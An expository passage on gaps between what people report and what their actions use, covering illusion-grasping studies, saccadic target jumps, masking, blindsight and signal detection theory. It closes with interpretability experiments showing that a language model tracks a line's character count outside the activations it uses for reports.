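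To test this, they used an illusion that changes apparent length but not the apparent positions of the ends. Nineteen people looked at wooden bars 1.5 to 5 cm long, each lying on a slanted four-sided figure. They adjusted a line on a laptop to match the bar's length, then picked the bar up by its ends. The illusion changed their matches by about 10% but had no detectable effect on their grip, even after correction for slope.

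This is a real difference between a report and an action, but it need not involve limited accessibility. The hand may use the positions of the ends, and people in the pencil-and-paper experiment could report those positions without being misled.

Whether an illusion affects the grip still depends on the conditions. In another experiment, a similar illusion did affect it when people lost sight of the object as they began to move. Smeets and colleagues suggest that people then rely more on size. Participants in Kopiske's experiment also lost sight of the disc, which may have contributed to the effect there.

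*A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* (Ozana and Ganel, 2020) used pairs of objects in which the larger one looked smaller. People opened their hands wider for the larger object but estimated it to be smaller. Differences in slope cannot explain these opposite results, because dividing an effect by a positive slope never changes its direction. The illusion could still partly affect grip. For example, if one object is 4 mm larger than the other, and the illusion reduces that difference by 6 mm in judgement and 2 mm in grip, people will judge the object to be 2 mm smaller but open their hands as if it were 2 mm larger.

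Researchers still disagree about whether illusions fool the hand. *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* (2024) reports that a grasp could follow an illusion, resist it or show the reverse effect, depending on conditions that affect how people combine their senses. It criticizes earlier meta-analyses for ignoring these conditions. An average across all the studies could therefore hide several different effects. Some illusions clearly affect reports more than grasps, but the evidence does not support a general rule that illusions leave grasping unaffected.

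### How to compare a report with an action

The dispute has produced three rules for any such comparison. One is that the report and the action should concern the same property of the same object, under the same conditions. For grasping, this may mean asking where an object's edges are instead of how wide it is. Asking a language model which of two lines of text is longer, then watching where it breaks one of them, would repeat the mismatch in Aglioti's experiment.

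Both measures also need calibration against real differences, which works only if each measure responds clearly to those differences. DF's estimates of block width barely changed with the real width, so dividing by their slope would make small fluctuations in her answers look like enormous effects. For her, the difference between the two measures' slopes is itself the evidence of a gap.

Finally, researchers should test the difference between the two effects directly, rather than infer it from one being significant and the other not. Haffenden and Goodale (1998) found a nonsignificant effect of 1.0 mm on grip, while Franz and colleagues found a significant effect of 1.47 mm. These two results differ by only 0.47 mm, with a standard error of about 0.6 mm, so they don't clearly conflict. Across six studies with the usual figures, including Aglioti's, the effect on grip ranged only from 0.95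 to 1.6 mm, even though their authors disagreed about whether the illusion fooled the hand.

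## Acting on things people say they did not see

Illusion experiments test whether a picture affects people's reports more than their movements. The difference is starker when the hand responds to an event that the person says did not happen. Researchers have found several such cases in healthy people, usually by changing something when the participants were unlikely to notice.

### Targets that move while the eyes are moving

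When people look at a new target, their eyes make a fast jump called a saccade, during which the brain partly suppresses vision. In 1979 Bridgeman and others shifted a target slightly just as the eyes began to move. People could not report the shift but could still point to the target's new position.

Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc (1986) studied how people point at a target that moves during a saccade. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (2013), a review by Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, including Pélisson and Prablanc, describes the experiment. Participants looked at and pointed to a target that appeared to one side. On random trials, the target jumped nearer or further away while their eyes were moving towards it. Participants could not see their hand once it started moving, so they could not guide it by sight. None of them reported a jump, but their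 hands landed nearer or further away by the same amount as the target had moved. These movements took about as long as ordinary ones, and the hand sped up and slowed down just as smoothly.

Small jumps go unnoticed partly because saccades are inaccurate. They typically fall about 10% short, and a smaller saccade then brings the eyes onto the target. If the target has jumped by a similar amount, the error on landing resembles an ordinary saccade error.

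In 1992 Prablanc and Martin moved the target sideways instead, so that the hand had to change direction. Again nobody noticed. The hand began to change course 142 to 167 ms after the target jumped and corrected about 90% of the error. The correction added 65 to 80 ms to movements that normally lasted 420 ms. The timing was much the same whether or not people could see their hand, so they were not simply watching the gap between hand and target. In a later experiment people corrected most of the error on the first trial, so they did not have to learn to do it.

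People make these corrections even when they see the jump. When Komilis, Pélisson and Prablanc delayed the jump until the hand set off, by which time the eyes had usually landed, people saw it clearly and still corrected for 88 to 100% of it. The corrections also seem to be involuntary. Pisella and others told participants to stop the movement if the target jumped, but their hands often followed it anyway. When Day and Lyon asked people to point to the opposite side from a jump, the hand first moved towards the target, after about 125 ms, and the deliberate response began at about 200 ms.

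These are good demonstrations that people can correct a movement without knowing that anything has changed. They are weaker evidence of limited accessibility, because correcting the reach requires only the target's current position. The target was in plain view after the saccade, and participants could presumably have said where it was. They failed to report that it had moved, but the correction may not have used that information.

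### The delay before people can say what changed

Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, measured how long people take to become aware of a change they do notice. Participants reached for an object that sometimes moved just as the hand set off. They had to correct the reach and call out "Tah!" as soon as they became aware of the movement. When the object moved, the hand's acceleration peaked at 107 ms instead of the usual 120 ms, and the researchers took this earlier peak as the start of the correction. The call came 420 ms after the object moved, more than 300 ms after that peak.

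Doing both tasks at once did not cause the delay. People corrected their reach just as quickly when they did not have to call out, and called out no sooner when they did not have to reach. Assuming that the call marked the moment of awareness, Castiello and colleagues concluded that the brain must process information for a considerable time before conscious experience arises.

That assumption may make the delay look longer than it is. A person who has become aware of a change must still decide to respond and start to speak, whereas the hand is already moving and only needs to alter its course. In Day and Lyon's experiment, participants began to follow an arbitrary instruction about the jump after about 200 ms, so the information was available for deliberate action by then. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap between automatic and deliberate use of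 the information may be closer to 75 ms than to 300 ms.

The gap between correcting a movement and reporting the change also depends on what changes. In *Measuring time to awareness* (1991), an object seemed to expand suddenly as people began to reach for it, and they called out only 150 ms after the first sign of a correction. The grip may have responded more slowly to a change in size, as it did when Paulignan and colleagues switched dowels, so the shorter gap doesn't necessarily mean that people became aware sooner.

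### Misjudging the direction of one's own hand

In the experiments so far, people misjudged or were slow to report something about the target. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people about their own movements. Thirteen people used a stylus to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's drawing of the line. On some trials the computer turned the line 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so participants had to steer the hand the other way to make the displayed line go straight ahead, which they did consistently.

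After each trial, the participants said which way they thought their hand had gone. They greatly underestimated how far it had veered, and nine of the 13 tended to name the wrong side. In another session, they closed their eyes and drew the direction they thought their hand had taken. These drawings were also inaccurate, so the errors did not come only from difficulty putting a movement into words.

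Fourneret and Jeannerod suggest that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. This fits the results, but the participants did not necessarily use those signals to draw the line. Someone who sees the line drifting right can push left until it looks straight, without any information about the real direction of the hand. The participants needed only the line they saw, and they could report that.

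People do notice larger mismatches. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, participants tracked a target while the researchers rotated the relation between movement and display. A rotation of 20 degrees made their movements less accurate and led them to change direction, but they did not distinguish it from no rotation in their reports. They noticed a rotation of 60 degrees. When the researchers removed the rotation partway through a movement, only the 60-degree rotation continued to affect performance.

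### Changes hidden behind a mask

A better test would have the hand respond to something no longer visible. Chen and Saunders (2016), in *Automatic adjustments toward unseen visual targets during grasping movements*, used a mask to do this, a picture that covers a brief image so quickly that people don't notice the image. Participants reached for smooth, irregular shapes on a rigid screen and touched them as if to pick them up. When the index finger was 20 cm away, the shape changed for 33 ms. A mask then covered it for 200 ms, and the original shape returned.

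For 26 people the shape briefly rotated by 20 degrees in either direction, and for another 15 it grew or shrank by 20%. On a third of the trials, the shape did not change before the mask appeared. Since the original shape always came back, participants gained nothing by responding to the change. When asked afterwards, only three of the 41 said they had noticed any changes, and Chen and Saunders left those three out of the analysis.

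The others' hands followed the changes they had not noticed. The effect was detectable after 250 ms for rotation and 300 ms for size, and it began to fade about 250 to 300 ms after the original shape returned. Clockwise and anticlockwise rotations differed by 40 degrees, but the resulting grip angles differed by at most 2.2 degrees. When the shape changed size, the grip changed by about 8% of that amount. These small effects are unsurprising, because the changed shape was visible for only a thirtieth of a second and the hand normally adjusts gradually.

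After asking people what they had noticed, Chen and Saunders told them about the changes and gave them 96 more trials, without reaching, in which they had to choose which of two shapes had appeared before the mask. Of the 24 people in the rotation experiment who had noticed nothing, 16 could do this, averaging 87% correct. In the size experiment, 4 of 14 could. Many people could therefore have reported the changes if they had been looking for them. The more important result is that the hands of the remaining 8 and 10 people, who performed at chance, also followed the changes, by about as much as everyone else's.

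With so few trials, scores of up to about 60% counted as "at chance", so some of these people may have seen a little. But if their hand movements relied on the same faint impression as their choices, people who chose more accurately should also have corrected their movements more. The two measures were not significantly correlated in either experiment, although the samples were small.

The researchers think the visual processing behind conscious perception is slower to separate events in time, so the mask wipes out the brief shape before people can perceive it, while the processing that guides the hand can still use the shape. They cite brain scans in which masked images lasting 30 to 50 ms activated the dorsal stream but not the ventral stream. Experiments that instead hid targets by flashing patterns to one eye have produced conflicting results. In one, people gradually learned to match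 their hands to the tilt of lines they could not see, but another team failed to replicate this.

### Blindsight

In blindsight, people deny seeing things but can often answer questions about them correctly. It results from damage to the primary visual cortex. Each half of the brain receives input from the opposite side of the visual scene, so damage to one half leaves the person blind, or apparently blind, on the other side.

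When the most studied patient, GY, was eight, a traffic accident destroyed the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain, except for a small area for central vision. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes him as saying that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". In ordinary eye tests, where people press a button when they see a spot of light, he hardly ever responded to spots on his right.

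The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz introduced the name "blindsight" and, in the 1970s, studied a patient called DB, who reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how Weiskrantz and others asked DB to guess instead of asking what he saw. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, his eye movements were only weakly related to its position, but where he pointed with a finger was clearly related to it, especially for larger targets. He could also guess well above chance whether he was shown an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line.

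In the forced-choice method, the person must choose one of a fixed set of answers, even if the choice feels like a guess. With two answers, someone who has no information will be right about half the time, so a consistently higher score shows that the person has some information.

In a 1997 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a black circle flashed during one of two short intervals and GY had to say which. When he knew where the circles might appear, he was right 98% of the time at one location and 97% at another. He reported being aware of something on 65% and 62% of those trials, so on about a third of them he was right without reporting awareness. Weiskrantz later distinguished two types of blindsight, one without any awareness and one in which the person feels that something happened but does not describe it as seeing.

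The contrast is sharper in a 2011 study by Persaud and others. They used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he was as accurate there as on his blind side. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (Michel and Lau, 2021) reports that he said he was aware of the stimulus on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side.

### How caution can look like blindness

In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith argued that blindsight might be poor but conscious vision in people who were reluctant to say they saw anything. Their argument relies on signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions with noisy information.

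Suppose that on each trial the visual system produces some amount of evidence that a stimulus is present, and that this amount varies because of noise. On blank trials, which have no stimulus, the amount follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On trials with a stimulus, the curve has the same shape but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d*′. If *d*′ is 0, the person cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart.

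The person also needs a rule for when to say "yes". The criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence they require, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive one means that the person is cautious about saying "yes". Let *H* be the proportion of stimulus trials on which they say "yes" and *F* the proportion of blank trials on which they do so. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

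where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) notes that people can shift their criterion according to the rewards for being right and the costs of being wrong.

Someone with *d*′ = 1 and *c* = 1.5 says "yes" only if the evidence exceeds 2, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which is 0.5. On trials with a stimulus, the evidence averages 1, so it must be more than one standard deviation above average for the person to say "yes". This happens on 16% of those trials, and the person misses the stimulus on the other 84%.

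Now the stimulus appears in one of two intervals, and the person has to pick one. They can choose whichever interval gave more evidence, however little that was, so the criterion no longer matters. The difference in evidence between the intervals averages 1. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two intervals add up. The chance that the difference favours the right interval is therefore the proportion of a bell curve below 1/√2, or 76%. The same information gives very different results depending on the question:

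| Criterion *c*, with *d*′ = 1 | Says "yes" when the stimulus is there | Says "yes" when it is not | Picks the right one of two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| 2 | 7% | 1% | 76% |

The cautious person with *c* = 1.5 still picks the right interval 73% of the time when we look only at pairs where they would have said "no" to both intervals. So someone who denies seeing anything and then guesses well may have just one source of information and a strict criterion.

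### Testing GY's sensitivity

Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested this explanation by measuring GY's sensitivity (*d*′) separately from his criterion for saying yes. If he had only one source of information, his *d*′ should be the same for yes-no questions as for forced choices, once they corrected for the √2 advantage of comparing two intervals.

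For stimuli that did not move, however, GY was more sensitive in forced choices than in yes-no questions, while healthy people showed no such difference. A strict criterion lowers the number of "yes" answers but should leave *d*′ unchanged, so it could not explain this result. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same pattern in two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The pattern did not appear when they showed the monkeys faint stimuli on the healthy side.

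The critics were partly right, though. In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 2 in yes-no questions and about 0 in forced choices. For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so caution about saying yes could alone explain the gap between what he reported and what he could guess.

Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that an unstable criterion might explain the result for still targets too. The formula for *d*′ assumes that the person applies the same criterion throughout. If the criterion drifts from trial to trial, the answers are noisier than the evidence, and the measured sensitivity falls. For example, if the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, a true *d*′ of 1 will be measured as about 0.7. Forced choices avoid this problem because they do not need a criterion. The order of GY's answers fitted this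 explanation.

### Is blindsight poor conscious vision?

Phillips, a philosopher, argues that all of this fits a single conscious signal, one so weak and strange that patients do not call it seeing. He thinks researchers should prefer this explanation because it assumes only what they already accept about ordinary vision. It also predicts that patients will acknowledge more if asked differently.

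People who say they did not see something sometimes say they were aware of it. Stoerig and Barth showed the patient GY bright spots on his blind side. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he almost never pressed it, except for spots near the centre of vision. When they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the supposedly blind area. Another patient, EY, went from reporting almost complete blindness to reporting almost complete awareness when Weiskrantz made a similar change to the question.

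Michel and Lau accept that some patients are sometimes aware of something, but doubt that this awareness explains their correct guesses. Patients may notice that something appeared, perhaps through learned cues such as their own eye movements, without being aware of what it was. In one study that Phillips cites, a patient reported awareness on more than half the trials but performed at chance in four of five tasks, so the awareness did not help much with the answers.

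They also rely on the difference between 43% and 3% awareness when accuracy was equal. Phillips replies that equal scores need not mean equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can use a traffic light's position to tell that it means stop, as accurately as someone who sees red. GY could have had a different kind of experience on his blind side and applied a stricter criterion to it. Michel and Lau answer that healthy people find it hard to hold different criteria for different places. They add that GY's reports changed with contrast, speed and position within the blind area, without matching changes in his accuracy.

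GY also bet on his own answers. He bet high about as often on his blind side as on his good side, so he was not generally more cautious on the blind side. But his bets there were less closely related to whether he was right. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall, but was less able to tell which answers were correct.

The deeper disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering. Michel and Lau propose that there is also a perceptual criterion, a level that neural activity must reach before a person experiences anything. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is there, yet we do not see faint elephants as a result. Some illusions also show up as changes in the criterion even though they seem to change what people see, such as when two beeps make a single flash look like two. On this view, a strict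 criterion might be why GY sees nothing, rather than evidence that he is hiding or overlooking something he sees.

The usual signal detection measures cannot separate a perceptual criterion from a rule for answering, because both produce the same pattern of "yes" and "no". GY's answers changed with the wording of the question, which favours Phillips, since a few words are more likely to change how someone answers than what they see. But "seeing" and "being aware" may also be different things, as Weiskrantz thought. The evidence does not rule out unconscious vision in GY, but it supports it less firmly than textbooks once suggested.

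Newer work suggests that complete blindness is less common in such patients than it once seemed. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), all eight patients reported some conscious vision or other sensation on their blind side. Four did so on more than 10% of trials. The other four did so less often, and some of their reports came when a patient had looked directly at the stimulus. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) cites studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose between four levels of clarity instead of just "seen" and "not seen". Such a scale lets a hesitant person report a weak experience, but it cannot show that the experience produced the correct guesses.

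### Is the information reportable?

Limited accessibility concerns what GY can state and reason with, whatever he experiences. When he says that the circle came in the first interval, he is stating a fact about it, even if he thinks he is guessing. By the definition used for the thermostat, the information is reportable because he can give it when asked in the right way. Under Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion, a forced choice would also count as a reasonable attempt to draw out the information. DF's answers about her blocks are different because she failed even when asked to choose between shapes.

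GY does seem less able than other people to put the information to new uses. Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his blind side and asked him to name the part where it was *not*. When the patch had high contrast, he wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to choose it (64%). If he had been able to reason with the information, he could have given the opposite answer.

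Phillips suggests that GY guessed as usual and reversed his answer only when he thought he had seen the patch, which was rare because his criterion for seeing was strict. The experimenters could check this by asking him to guess the patch's location on every trial and then name the other location. If he could do that, he had misunderstood when to reverse his answer. If he still named the patch's location, he would be limited in how he could use the information.

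### Which of the hand experiments the objection affects

Phillips limits his argument about blindsight to deliberate choices and sets aside fast, automatic corrections of hand movements. But the criterion objection applies wherever the evidence for a gap is that people did not mention something.

People who don't report a target shift may just be cautious about saying they saw one. Ordinary errors in saccades add a lot of noise, so a sensible person would report a jump only if the evidence was unusually strong. Asking people to choose between "nearer" and "further" after each jump would avoid this problem. But even if they chose at chance, they might still know where the target was, which is all they needed to reach for it.

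The objection also weakens the evidence from the interviews after the masking experiment, since most people in the rotation group could identify the changes when they tried. It is weaker against the results from people who performed at chance, because those results came from forced choices. The masking experiment is therefore the best evidence among these studies that a healthy person's hand can use visual information the person cannot report. A stronger version would give each person many more trials and check that people's hands still responded when their scores were very close to 50%.

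Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants had to report a direction and could not say they had noticed nothing, so caution about saying "yes" cannot explain their answers. They may still have been biased towards the direction of the line they saw, which would make their reports wrong even if they retained some information about the hand. Researchers could test this by checking whether the reported direction changed with the hand's real direction when the visible line stayed the same.

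People in Castiello's experiment did report the change, so the objection applies only to the timing of their reports. Someone with a stricter criterion would wait for more evidence before calling out. That wait, plus the time needed to start speaking, could account for much of the delay. Whether awareness itself is slow remains disputed. Phillips, in *Postdiction and the speed of consciousness*, rejects an argument that awareness must be slow because later events can change how people perceive earlier ones.

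Speed probably explains the delayed calls and may explain the masking results, if the mask arrives in time to disrupt perception but too late to stop the hand. The information becomes reportable a moment later in the delayed calls, but under masking it may never become reportable. Speed cannot explain why people misjudged the direction of their hand, since they answered after the movement had finished. It does not explain blindsight either, because GY had time to consider his answers and still said he was guessing.

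## A language model that uses a character count it is not poised to report

Researchers can change chosen activations in a language model, so they can test more directly than in people whether an action and a report depend on the same information. One of the clearest cases involves the length of a line of text.

When a document has lines of a fixed width, a model that continues the text must predict where each line will break, which requires the length of the line so far. The model receives tokens, which vary in length, so it has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last break.

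Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether a model is ready to report this count while using it. They work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Global workspace theory

The design of the experiments comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, much like Fodor's modules. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Speech is one of the processes that can read it, which would explain why people can usually report what they are conscious of.

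The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that being conscious of something is just having it available through a global workspace. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they proposed that neurons with long-range connections form this workspace. They describe two signs of it in the brain, ignition and limited capacity. In ignition, activity either spreads suddenly and sustains itself or dies away about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. Limited capacity is why someone absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

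Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations in the model that behave like the contents of a workspace. Such representations should be available for report, respond to instructions to think about something, carry the intermediate steps of reasoning and serve many tasks. They should also be few, and routine processing should run without them. The researchers searched only for representations that are available for report, then tested whether these meet the other conditions. The conditions resemble Block's definition of access consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

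### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later in the text. It is computed from the effects of small changes to activations. If a researcher slightly increases one number in an activation at a middle layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. The resulting change in one number at the final layer, divided by the original change, is a derivative. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so there are millions of these derivatives, and the table of all of them is called a Jacobian.

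A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, over the positions in each sample and over all the later positions that a change could affect:

*J* = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)]

Here *h* is an activation and E means the average. Each layer has its own *J*.

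Suppose pushing an activation by 0.01 in one direction raises the final score for "forty" by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in three prompts. The slopes are 3, 2 and 1, so the average is 2. The same size push in another direction raises the score by 0.06 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.03 in the other two. The average slope for this second direction is 0, so it adds nothing to the lens's score for "forty", even though it strongly raises the final score in one prompt.

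To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by *J*, which estimates what the activation would contribute to the final layer. The model's last step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher looks at the tokens with the highest scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that this step divides all the scores by the same amount, which does not change their order. The order depends only on how well the activation matches each token's J-lens vector, a fixed list of numbers. If the vector for "forty" in a toy network is (1.5, 1) and the vector for "tree" is (0.5, −1), the activation (2, 1) scores 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4 for "forty" and 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0 for "tree".

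Older methods also turn activations into words. The logit lens skips *J* and applies the model's last step to a middle layer, as if every layer encoded information the same way. It works fairly well in late layers and badly in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a table trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer early. One question required the model to identify a planet before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from an early stage.

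Unlike a probe, the J-lens needs no examples labelled with the quantity of interest, and it relies on an activation's effects on the output instead of on correlations. But it approximates those effects by averaging the effects of small changes, so it can miss information that affects the output differently in different contexts or only through large changes.

### From the lens to the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each in a positive amount. The number is limited because the vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so without a limit J-lens vectors could add up to almost any activation. For any real activation, a program searches for the closest match in the J-space. That match is the J-space part of the activation, and the remainder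 lies outside the J-space.

The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It has recognisable content only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through. At earlier layers the lens gives mostly noise, and at later ones it mainly shows the next token.

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but several of them may relate to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the earlier words across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer.

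### Wrapping lines without the number

In the main experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model three tasks on 11 short, multi-line passages. The first was to continue the text, breaking the line at the right column. The second was to state the character count. The third was to give the first letter of the count, which required the number but didn't require the model to output it. They recorded how often two-digit numbers or number words appeared among the lens's top three tokens.

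The researchers also intervened with a swap, which measures how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains and exchanges the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "Spanish" and 0.2 of "French" ends up with 0.2 of "Spanish" and 5 of "French", and the rest of the activation stays the same. For the counts, they swapped each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

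The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. While it continued the text, almost no numbers appeared in the J-space, and the swap did not move the line break. When it had to state the count for one passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions. The model answered 46, and after the swap it answered 65. An exact exchange would have produced 66, so the swap moved the count to the right range but did not control it precisely. When the model had to give the first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from F to S.

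An empty readout would normally be weak evidence, because the lens might be bad at detecting counts. But the same lens detected them in the same passages when the task called for a number. So the count seems to take a different form, or at least one that is much easier for the lens to detect, when the model has to report it or work with it.

The swap's failure to move the line break is weaker evidence that the model wraps lines using information outside the J-space. We would expect this result if the model does so, but exchanging two amounts does very little when both are close to zero, as they should be if the J-space contains no numbers.

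This experiment also doesn't identify the information that determines where the line breaks, but Dehaene and Naccache note that earlier research showed that language models keep track of the characters in a line.

### Naming one language and writing another

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment that avoids the problem with the swap, because the relevant word is in the J-space during every task. They gave the model eight passages, each in a language that was obvious from the text but never named, and then swapped the language's J-lens vector for another one throughout the question that followed.

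When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and applied a swap from Spanish to French, it said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answers also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and from the peseta to the franc for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text.

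| Task | Is the information in the J-space? | Does the swap change the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text with line breaks | almost never | no |
| State the character count | yes | yes |
| Give the first letter of the count | yes, most often | yes |
| Continue a Spanish text | yes | no |
| Notice a sentence in another language | yes | hardly ever |
| Name the language | yes | yes |
| Name an author or currency | yes | yes |

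The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the language tasks, but the swap shows that the model's Spanish writing did not depend on it. An observer who saw the word there while the model was writing Spanish might have wrongly concluded that it was guiding the writing. Information can be decodable without being used, and here the model used the same information for one task and not for another.

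One objection is that the J-space might make a small contribution to the writing that other clues easily outweigh, since every word of a Spanish text is a clue to how it should continue. A weaker objection is that the model could still pick up the language from the passage, because the researchers changed only the activations over the question. The passage was equally available when the model named the language, yet its answer followed the swap.

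### How much reasoning depends on the J-space?

In both experiments, the researchers changed J-lens vectors, but they did not show that other representations of the same concept would have affected the answers less. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations without the lens and split them into two parts.

Researchers used 90 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, the model has to get from webs to a spider before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the model's activations over several prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which usually accounted for 10 to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Then they swapped one concept for another using only one of the two parts.

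| What the researchers swapped | Prompts on which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 28% |
| Everything outside, with the concept's J-space content held at its normal values | 6% |

The result in the last row explains much of the result in the row above it. A change outside the J-space can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. Preventing this removed most of the effect. So the J-space has most of the influence on this kind of reasoning, although it is the smaller part of the representation.

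The same pattern was stronger for report. When the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so the result for report partly follows from the method. This is less of a problem for the reasoning prompts. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although the researchers had not changed the vectors for those numbers. Swaps of the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which makes it unlikely that the vector for "ant" simply encoded the number 6 as well.

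Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space. At every token, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. Deleting vectors over the widest range of layers brought performance on two-step questions close to zero. In a set of 14 tasks, the model still did about as well at judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text. It became much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

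Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that the model can still do without the J-space "automatic". This label explains little if we can only tell whether a task is automatic by removing the J-space and testing the model. For example, the model did worse on trivia questions without the J-space, although recalling a single fact seems fairly automatic. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

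### The model can report the count when asked

The model can report the character count as soon as it is prompted to, unlike DF, who could not report a block's width however experimenters asked. The limit applies only to the model's activations during line-wrapping, which do not hold the count in the form the model uses for reports.

If "poised to report" covers whatever the model would say when asked, the count qualifies. The J-lens measures a narrower property, namely whether an activation, as it stands, tends to lead to a particular word across many contexts.

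Gurnee and colleagues say that the same information is available in all three tasks. That is plausible, but the model might instead count the characters again when it has to report them. Researchers could test this by changing the count outside the J-space that controls the line break, then asking for the length of the line. If the answer changed along with the break, both would depend on the same count. If only the break changed, the model would have two counts, and the one behind the line break would be inaccessible in a sense much closer to DF's case.

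Gurnee and colleagues compare line-wrapping with blindsight because in both cases information affects behaviour without being reported. This comparison is better than the one with DF, since the blindsight patient GY could also answer correctly when experimenters asked in a suitable way.

Dehaene and Naccache describe a test that Gurnee and colleagues ran in response to their comments, similar to the one in which GY had to say where a patch was *not*. The model read a passage that implied a country, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the J-lens vector for "France" in the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Giving an answer and deliberately withholding it can therefore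 depend on different representations of the same concept, which is one more reason to test the two abilities separately in people.

### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work as outside experts, were enthusiastic. They see close parallels between their own theory and the J-space's limited capacity, wide influence on the rest of the network and role in deliberate reasoning. They call the movement of the character count into the J-space a neat demonstration of automatically processed information becoming accessible.

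They cite Aglioti's experiment with the Ebbinghaus illusion as a human parallel, though the patient DF would have been a better example because later evidence has cast doubt on the illusion result. They also mention that a model's account of how it added two numbers can differ from how it actually added them.

They list many differences between the brain and a transformer, the type of network behind Claude. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The model has no body, and conversations do not change its long-term connections, so it forms no lasting memories of events. It can also access every earlier token equally well, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.

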